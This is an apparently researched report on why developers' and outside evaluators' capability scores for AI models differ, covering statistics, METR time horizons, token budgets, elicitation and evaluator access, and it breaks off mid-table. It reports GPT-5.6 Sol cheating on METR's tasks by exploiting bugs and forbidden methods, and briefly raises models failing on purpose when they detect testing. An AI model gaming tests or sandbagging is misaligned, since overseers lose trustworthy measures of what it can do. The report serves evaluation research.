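### Epoch AI's check on eight developers

Epoch AI used a test of this kind to reach its conclusion that developers rarely overstate their scores on GPQA Diamond. From each of eight developers it took the best-performing model that it had also tested itself:

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
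| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.59 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | 0.32 |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. All the p-values are well above 0.05, so none of the gaps is statistically significant.

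Epoch AI's method counts its own sampling error but treats the developer's score as exact. Including the developer's error would make the gaps even less significant, which wouldn't change the conclusion, but it would also make the test less able to detect exaggeration. On the other hand, Epoch AI's standard errors seem to come mostly from the choice of questions, since 198 questions give an error of two or three points however often anyone repeats the test. Both sides used the same questions, so a paired comparison could have been much more sensitive, but Epoch AI would have needed the developers' answers to each question.

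The test can detect only large exaggerations. A gap had to exceed 3.9 points for Grok 4, and 6.3 points for Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, to count as significant. A developer that gained two or three points by publishing the best of several runs would have passed. Epoch AI mentions that developers could also raise a score by asking the model each question many times and submitting its most common answer. It found no evidence that anyone had done this, but it would have missed a small gain.

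Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points in the developers' favor. This count excludes Mistral, which had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. Seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in eight, so the pattern may be luck. It also fits the small advantage that an honest developer should have with its own model.

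The choice of one model per developer matters more, because it leaves out the 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On that model, the ten-point gap between Anthropic's score and Epoch AI's was more than three times Epoch AI's margin of error. Anthropic's entry in the table is Opus 4.1, whose scores agree. The comparison therefore shows only that these eight scores were not wildly inflated on one popular multiple-choice test, and it doesn't establish similar agreement for every model Epoch AI has tested.

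### Three successes in ten attempts, or six

Evaluators often run long hacking tests only a few times, because each attempt is expensive. AISI built a simulated attack on a company's network, called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours by AISI's estimate. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which completed it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

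The success rate doubled, but with so few attempts this is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. The formulas above are unreliable for numbers this small, so statisticians use Fisher's exact test instead. If the checkpoints were equally good, the nine successes in 20 attempts would fall at random between the two groups of ten. The test shows that a random split would be at least as uneven as six to three 37% of the time. The same test gives 11% for Heron's 12 files against 6.

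The 95% confidence intervals for the true success rates also overlap widely, running from 7% to 65% for three successes in ten attempts and from 26% to 88% for six in ten. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

AISI was probably right that the newer checkpoint was stronger. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it. AISI could learn more from the same attempts by comparing how many steps each checkpoint completed, because an attempt that stops at step 30 is much better than one that stops at step 5, although both count as failures. The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps.

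If a developer reported 3 successes in 10 attempts and an outside evaluator reported 6, running more attempts would be a better use of their time than arguing about harnesses, because chance could explain the gap. A developer's report that a model failed every time also needs caution, since a model with a true success rate of 26% will fail ten attempts in a row about one time in twenty.

### How METR fits a time horizon

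Error bars are much wider for a time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. One very slow person affects this mean less than an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

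METR fits the curve by finding the time horizon and steepness that make the model's actual successes and failures most probable. The time horizon therefore depends on the model's results on tasks of every length, including very short ones. Some tasks closely resemble one another, so METR groups them into families and gives each task in a large family less weight.

To calculate the error bars, METR randomly draws task families from its collection, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and it can draw the same item more than once. It refits the curve to these results and repeats the process many times. The confidence interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting time horizons.

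METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and said the error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction. With error bars of that size, if two groups measured the same model on separate sets of tasks, one estimate would have to be about 2.7 times the other for the difference to be statistically significant, so estimates of four and eight hours would not conflict. Comparisons on the same tasks can detect somewhat smaller differences, because models tend to do well and badly on the same ones.

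### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or 270

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. Error bars do not account for this cheating. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids.

METR usually counts attempts that involved cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. When it dropped those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of attempts.

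Marking cheating as failure shows what the model does within the rules, but it probably understates what the model can do, because it may have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Dropping the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. It also left METR with no data on several long tasks, which matter most for a model this capable.

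METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, because the result depended too heavily on which attempts it identified as cheating and how it treated them. METR uses software and staff to flag suspicious attempts, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the marks. This process can miss cheating, which raises the score, or penalise a legitimate shortcut, which lowers it. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

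METR relied instead on scores from other tests, which OpenAI had shared under a confidentiality agreement, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research, and that it could not fully automate AI research. That judgement was reasonable, but it was less independent than METR's own measurement would have been, because the scores came from the developer. The trend also gives little evidence about whether a new model has jumped ahead of it.

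If a developer and an evaluator disagree about a model that cheats, they should first exchange their scoring rules and the number of attempts whose scores they changed. Each can then rescore its own results under the other's rule. If the gap disappears, they disagree only about how to score what the model did. To find out what the model can do without cheating, somebody has to fix the bugs it exploited and run those tasks again.

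### How much the choice of curve matters

Seemingly minor statistical choices can also change a model's estimated time horizon. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had made its curves slightly too shallow. The correction reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable methods, focusing mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon was then about 12 hours.

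Fitting different curves changed Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon by a factor of about 1.5. One reason is that METR's standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but even strong models occasionally fail those. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, which increases the task length at which it predicts 50% success. When METR changed all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now strictly better.

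The choice of tasks had a similar effect. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them the time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models, the estimate changed by only 5–10%. The drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from a handful of tasks about optimising code, which the model seems to be good at in general. Training on the public tasks could also cause such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that the model had not trained on them.

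Task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of its longest tasks, which makes the best models look better than they are. Correcting for this could lower the figure for Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, although METR is very unsure of the size of the effect.

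Most of these changes lower the estimates for recent models, but the results generally stay within the published intervals, which METR thinks mainly reflect which tasks are in the collection. A correction can also raise the estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, accounts for people who tried a task and failed, whose attempts METR ignores when it sets the task's length. This raised time horizons by 28–47%.

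METR publishes its data and code, so outsiders can make these checks. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, used results from 26 models to estimate how hard each task is for AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

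None of this changes the overall trend much. The time horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. But the figure for any one model is uncertain, and a developer could report a time horizon 50% higher than METR's from the same results without doing anything improper.

### Too few long tasks

The estimates are least certain for the most capable models, because hardly any of the tasks are long enough to challenge them. When METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, it roughly doubled the number lasting eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. Only five last 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and none is longer than 30 hours. An estimate of 270 hours therefore extrapolates to at least nine times the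 length of the longest task. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol could rank below it or far above it, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

AISI has the same difficulty with hacking. Only six of the tasks it uses to calculate time horizons take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI had limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, partly because models without the limit succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. When a model passes all the longest tasks, its results establish a minimum for its ability but no maximum. Two evaluators could then publish very different time horizons without either having evidence against the other.

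METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A computer cannot mark work like that, so the score depends on the markers' opinions. To tell whether a gap on such tasks came from the model or from the markers, the developer and the evaluator would each need to mark a sample of the other's results without seeing the original marks.

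## Comparing how hard each side tried to bring out the capability

When mismatched tests, chance and scoring rules don't explain a gap, one side may have brought out more of the model's capability than the other. Elicitation takes skill, time and money, and evaluators differ widely in how much of each they put into it.

### What elicitation consists of

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to bring out more of a model's capability. The prompt that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores in CAISI's tests contained only instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence.

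The tools in the harness matter too. A debugger, for example, lets a model watch a program crash instead of having to guess the cause. Harnesses also manage memory, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. On long tasks, some harnesses use compaction, which replaces the early part of the record with a summary so the model can continue.

Besides tokens, evaluators may limit the hours, dollars or turns that each attempt uses (a turn is one action by the model and the response to it). They also decide how many attempts to allow. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). One evaluator could therefore report 10% and another 65% even if the model behaved the same way for both.

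Testers can remove some refusals by switching off the filters around a model. A safeguards-off version also lacks the refusals that the developer trained into the model itself. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test in which a model must design genetic sequences that get past the screening of DNA orders. The version intended for release refused outright, while the safeguards-off version found, in most attempts, a known but impractical way past one commercial screening program.

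Fine-tuning, the most laborious option, means training the model further on examples of the task, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss models. It may bring out skills that prompts don't, but somebody has to supply the examples. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that fine-tuning couldn't bring out a model's ability to find kinds of software flaws that humans haven't discovered.

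### Why a low score proves less than a high one

Completing a task by legitimate means shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have taken a test that didn't bring it out. Failure is therefore good evidence of inability only if the test has high sensitivity, meaning that it would probably detect the ability if the model had it.

A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, as long as the successes are genuine. When two such scores differ by more than chance explains, the higher one is the better guide to capability, and the lower one doesn't contradict it. For example, Heron's failures in the evaluator's test are no reason to doubt the 12 files it read for its developer. Likewise, if the evaluator had got 12 and the developer 6, the developer could not dismiss the 12 by showing that it had run its own test properly.

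The rule fails when the successes aren't genuine. A model may have seen the answers in training, or it may cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. A model that can keep guessing until it is told it is right will also eventually pass any multiple-choice question. Before accepting the higher of two scores, a reader should find out whether anyone checked how the model succeeded.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that evaluations can never set an upper bound on a model's abilities. Nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is as good as it could be, so a better harness or more training might always turn a failure into a success. They are right that failure can't prove inability, but it can still be strong evidence of it. A model that fails after weeks of work by skilled testers is much less likely to have the ability than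 one that fails after an afternoon of testing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a failure that deserves some weight. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking by having it look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. The harness could pursue many lines of investigation at once, campaigns lasted several days, and software confirmed which findings were real. Sol found credible flaws but never turned them into a complete working attack. This is much stronger evidence of a limit on the model's ability than a failed hacking exercise with a small budget, although OpenAI still describes its evaluations as a lower bound on capability.

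### What a better harness adds

In 2024, Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tested whether language models could exploit software flaws. One set of tasks involved buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of them. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a new harness with tools that human security researchers use, such as a debugger. According to Barnett and Thiergart, the model's score rose to 71% with one attempt per task and 100% with several. Most of the improvement therefore came from the harness, and the rest came from the extra attempts.

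The tasks were small exercises, so neither score showed that GPT-4 Turbo was capable of dangerous hacking. But it could exploit such flaws, and the 5% score wrongly suggested that it could not.

METR had similar trouble the same year when it tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. A little work on the harness raised the model's performance substantially, and many of its remaining failures still looked fixable. METR concluded that it could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities in the time it had.

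Developers have since become more helpful. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a version with safeguards turned off, access to the model's unedited reasoning, and a guide for outside testers on setting up Codex, its coding harness. METR still could not get a robust estimate of the model's time horizon, but this time the main obstacle was the model's cheating.

General-purpose harnesses also seem to matter less than they did. In January 2025, o3-mini did far better on SWE-bench Verified with OpenAI's internal tools than with an open-source harness. But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that the developers' own coding harnesses did no better than METR's default ones with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of the harnesses METR described, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and repeats. Barnett and Thiergart had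 suggested in 2024 that newer models might need less help from a harness because developers would train them to work as agents. METR's result fits that prediction, but it covers only two models and one kind of work.

SecureBio's results for GPT-5.6 Sol support the same conclusion. Without Codex, the model scored about 54% on a virology test, 60% on a molecular biology test and 68% on World-Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. OpenAI's system card lists SecureBio's best results as 53.5%, 60.0% and 68.3%, so Codex does not appear to have improved any of them. This is unsurprising because the model has little need for coding tools to answer test questions. When OpenAI ran 350 of SecureBio's virology questions itself, the model scored 55.5%. The two-point difference from SecureBio's score is well within chance, so the developer's and outside evaluator's results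 agree.

An outside evaluator with a simple harness should therefore get a fair result on knowledge questions, and perhaps on ordinary software tasks. But in specialised work such as finding flaws in browsers, a model may not succeed at all without the right tools, so a developer's better harness could still plausibly explain a gap between the two sides' results.

### The computer that the test runs on

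The power of the computers an agent works on affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports testing one model setup on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different amounts of computing resources. The scores with the most and least resources differed by 6 percentage points, which can be more than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard.

According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's work, raising resources to about three times the test's specification mostly prevented spurious crashes. Above that level, extra resources helped agents solve tasks they could not solve before. Preventing crashes corrects a fault in the test, but giving agents a more powerful computer is a form of elicitation, because an attacker could rent one.

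Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. Its makers ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than necessary, then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. Agents now time out and crash less often than on version 3.0. If a developer and an evaluator both use the new limits, they can largely rule out resource limits as the reason their scores differ.

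### How far scores rise with the token budget

The budget often matters more than the harness. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than evaluators normally use. The researchers, most of them at AISI, also let the models submit new answers after the first. The average gains, in percentage points, varied greatly between tests:

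| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens, upper end) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
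| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so adding them would count some successes twice. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems. The larger budget added little on the two software tests, but their usual budgets were already large. Raising a smaller budget still helps a lot. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%.

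The gains from resubmitting are somewhat inflated. McFadyen and colleagues credited a model with any correct answer it submitted, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, this feedback raised the gain from 9 points to 25.

Hacking scores keep rising over a much wider range of token budgets. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two simulated attacks, one of them AISI's The Last Ones. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The earlier checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

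AISI explains that longer tasks need more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for judging danger. AISI found this relationship in hacking and software tasks, and it may not hold in other fields.

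A larger token budget can greatly increase a model's measured time horizon. AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Two evaluators who chose those budgets would appear to disagree by a factor of seven about the same model. The higher figure is uncertain, though, because the longest task in AISI's collection takes 12 hours.

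### One million tokens against a hundred million

CAISI's budget of 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and its hacking challenges can't be compared directly with AISI's 100 million, because the two count tokens differently. AISI's totals include all input and output, whereas CAISI gives unique input 23% of the weight of output and total input 2%. This makes a large difference because an agent's harness usually resends the whole record to the model at every turn, so most of the tokens in a long run are repeated input.

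Suppose a model writes 400,000 tokens in a run, and its harness feeds it 400,000 tokens of unique input and 20 million tokens of input in total. AISI would count 20.4 million tokens. CAISI would count

400,000 + 0.23 × 400,000 + 0.02 × 20,000,000 = 892,000

so the run would just fit within its budget. On these proportions, CAISI's budget is a little under a quarter of AISI's, not a hundredth. It could never exceed half, because even a run consisting almost entirely of repeated input would reach CAISI's limit at about 50 million tokens. For short hacking challenges AISI's own limit is 50 million, which makes the two budgets closer still.

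CAISI doesn't always use the smaller budget. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes ten attempts by Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Kimi K3 completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average.

CAISI gave every model the same harness and budget when it compared DeepSeek V4 with American models. This is a sensible way to rank models, but it doesn't show the most that any of them can do, and even the ranking may depend on the budget. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. One recent model's 80% time horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. V4's hacking score is therefore best read as a lower bound, and a larger budget could narrow or widen its gap with GPT-5.5. Running both models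 on a sample of the challenges with several budgets would show which.

### What published studies leave out

Academic researchers also act as outside evaluators, and their papers often lack the information needed for such a comparison. Gringras and Salahshoor audited this literature in *Frontier Lag* (2026), searching 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 and identifying 18,574 papers that tested language models. They first posted the audit in May 2026 and revised it in September.

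For 12,668 of the papers, the tested model could be compared with the best one publicly available at the time, using Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median paper's model was 10.5 points behind, a bigger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

Most papers don't say when their authors ran the tests, so the auditors often had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points. That figure is more reliable, although researchers who record their dates may also choose models more carefully.

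The audit's findings on disclosure matter more here. Only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models, and 2% of the abstracts, reported whether reasoning was on or off. About half of all the abstracts audited drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. If such a paper reports that AI can't do something and a developer reports that its latest model can, the two may not conflict.

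Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a newer model or better elicitation, though some of the failures would surely remain.

### Whether developers try hard enough on their own models

Developers may fail to bring out their models' full capabilities, even though they know those models best. In 2025, critics argued that developers were underestimating their models' dangerous capabilities and publishing too little for outsiders to tell by how much.

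Their best example came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built by METR. On part of it, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model. The gap between the two testers' scores for the older model was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but the critics said it should have explained why. The cause could have been poor elicitation or something more innocent, such as different time limits or hardware.

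The critics also objected that OpenAI and Anthropic gave models only one attempt at AI research tasks, although people can often run a model several times and keep the best result. Google DeepMind also originally allowed a single attempt on its one test of this kind, and the score was about 0.15. When Google DeepMind recalculated the score to allow for several attempts, it rose to about 0.72.

These examples are selective, as the critics admitted, and a few cases can't show how common the problem is. But they show that an outsider can get much more out of a model than its developer reports, even without the developer's inside knowledge. By the lower-bound argument, the outsider's score should count for more in such cases.

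OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 answers part of the criticism. It reports how scores change with reasoning effort instead of giving a single figure, says OpenAI tried various prompts and harnesses, and includes results from outside evaluators. Readers still can't tell whether OpenAI tried hard enough, but they can at least see whether more reasoning was still raising scores.

Weak elicitation matters more when the developer used a low score to conclude that a model had not reached a threshold. OpenAI already treats all three GPT-5.6 models as having reached its "High" threshold for both biology and hacking, so a missed ability at that level would not change which threshold applies. But it used low scores to conclude that the models had not reached "Critical", the next level up, or a threshold for AI self-improvement.

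### Trying harder than an attacker would

The opposite worry is that testers may achieve things no real attacker could. They may have a huge budget, a harness built by specialists, or a version of the model without safeguards that the public can't get. They may also tell the model whether each answer is right, as McFadyen and colleagues did. A high score under those conditions could make a model look more dangerous than it is in practice.

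The right amount of effort depends on who the test is meant to represent. An evaluator who wants to know what a novice could do with the public product should leave the safeguards on, use an ordinary harness and set a modest budget. One worried about a hostile government should assume it has specialists, money and perhaps a stolen copy of the model. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone with the skill can remove its refusals and fine-tune it, so testing without safeguards is realistic from the start.

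Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing for misuse works only if the testers are better than the attackers at getting results from the model. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not outdo governments. An AI system acting on its own isn't limited by a human attacker's skill, and it might use abilities that no human tester had brought out.

Large token budgets are usually not excessive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a hacking attempt limited to 50 million tokens at around $10, and the highest at under $60, which almost any attacker could afford. Raising the limit also takes no special skill, so a developer could not reasonably dismiss an outsider's result just because it took 50 million tokens.

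The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on that research, proposes judging a budget by its cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $50. Cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once extra tokens mainly prolong hopeless attempts. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible one for representing an attacker who cares about cost. An attacker who needs only one success against a valuable target might spend well beyond that.

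Instant feedback is realistic for some tasks but not others. A hacker can usually see at once whether a break-in worked, while someone working on a biological weapon may need weeks in a laboratory to learn whether a model's advice was correct. A score that depends on instant feedback is therefore better evidence of real-world capability in hacking than in biology.

If the developer and the evaluator have different attackers in mind, both scores may be right for their own purposes. Each side should say which attacker it is modelling, and then they should argue about which one is relevant to the decision.

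### Signs that a test has missed something

The most useful sign is a score that was still rising when the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

McFadyen and colleagues measure growth in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and treat anything under one point as weak. Suppose Heron had read 10 of the 20 files by the time it had used 5 million tokens, and 12 by 10 million. That is a gain of 10 points from a doubling of tokens, or about 33 points per tenfold increase, so Heron's developer would have no grounds for calling 12 the limit. On AISI's short hacking challenges, the growth rates of all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues studied were still above one point at 50 million tokens.

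A flat curve is more reassuring, but it can have several causes. On The Last Ones, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview levelled off before 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos was already completing most of the steps. A curve can also flatten because the harness limits the number of turns or handles long records badly. Repeating a few tasks with a different harness would help show which cause applies.

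Another sign that a score may be too low is that the model failed for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested, such as putting a correct answer in the wrong format, giving up early, or losing its work when a tool crashed. AISI's first checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computer network that came before the equipment. As AISI pointed out, that failure revealed little about whether the model could attack industrial systems. Evaluators should read a sample of failed attempts and report what share they could plausibly have fixed. If that share is high, the score is probably too low. A model might also fail on purpose if it recognised that it was being tested, and ordinary elicitation might not reveal this.

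Refusals can lower a score a lot if the evaluator counts them as wrong answers. SecureBio corrects for them in some comparisons, because Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on certain biology tests. OpenAI reports some results both ways. On its test of practical knowledge for making biological weapons, GPT-5.4 scored 65% when refusals counted as failures and 83.8% when they counted as successes. OpenAI's warning level for this test is 80%, the score of a panel of experts, so whether the model reaches it depends on how refusals are counted. The lower score assumes the model would have answered every refused question incorrectly, and the higher score assumes it would have answered them all correctly. An evaluator would have to test the model with its safeguards turned off to find out how many it could answer.

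## Judging each side's access, time and independence

An outside evaluator usually needs the developer's help to test a closed model without its safeguards. The developer also decides what else the evaluator may see, how long it may test and sometimes what it may publish. These terms affect how likely the evaluator is to discover what the model can do and how freely it can report its findings.

### What an outside evaluator may lack

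*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model from information about it and from time to test it. It divides access to the model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model text and read its replies. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator fine-tune the model and see some of its internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

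An evaluator with no access before release has to test the public product. The product's safeguards can hide some of the model's abilities, and limits on customer requests can leave the evaluator with too few attempts for a statistically significant result. The likely error is a false negative, where the test misses an ability the model has.

A safeguards-off version makes that error less likely, but a reader could mistake its score for what the public can get. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the safeguards-off version of OpenAI's model scored 69.8% on a test of evading DNA order screening, while every version with full production safeguards refused all the requests. An evaluator needs both kinds of version to report on capability and on safeguards.

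Evaluators may also be unable to see the model's raw reasoning, the full text it writes while working towards an answer. Customers often see only a summary. The full text can show whether a model failed because it couldn't do the task or because it declined to try. It can also expose a false positive, such as a correct answer the model got by finding the answer key.

An evaluator's lack of fine-tuning access matters most when customers can fine-tune the model, because an attacker could then bring out abilities that the evaluator missed.

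Seeing a model's probabilities mainly makes an evaluator's results more precise. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read off the 60% directly. An evaluator who sees only the replies has to ask the question repeatedly, and after ten tries the estimate will typically be off by about 15 percentage points (√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) = 0.15). Reading off the probability works only if the model answers immediately, because a model that reasons first may reach a different answer each time.

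Evaluators also make errors when they lack information. An evaluator who hasn't seen the developer's standing instructions to the model may conclude that it can't do a task when it has been told to refuse. One who doesn't know what the model was trained on may mistake a memorised answer for a skill. The developer's own test results would help an evaluator spot such mistakes, but developers don't always share them. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That is better than nothing, but METR had no way to check it.

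Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests and basic prompting, because they don't have time to build a custom harness or rerun tests that went wrong. This mostly causes false negatives, although a rushed evaluator may also publish a surprising success without repeating it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer tests cause delay, however, and the developer may keep changing the model during them and release something quite different from what the evaluator tested.

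Developers have good reasons to limit access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model and accidental exposure of secrets. Google supported the project, and developers benefit if people take these risks seriously, but Charnock and colleagues, who want wider access, describe many of the same risks. For example, someone who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and design. Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage most of the risk by keeping the model on their own servers and giving evaluators temporary, limited accounts.

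Evaluators also have information to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to fully trust evaluators' independence or results if they lack privacy. A developer that can read an evaluator's questions as they arrive on its servers could train its next model on them.

### Two scales for access and assurance

Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels:

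| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
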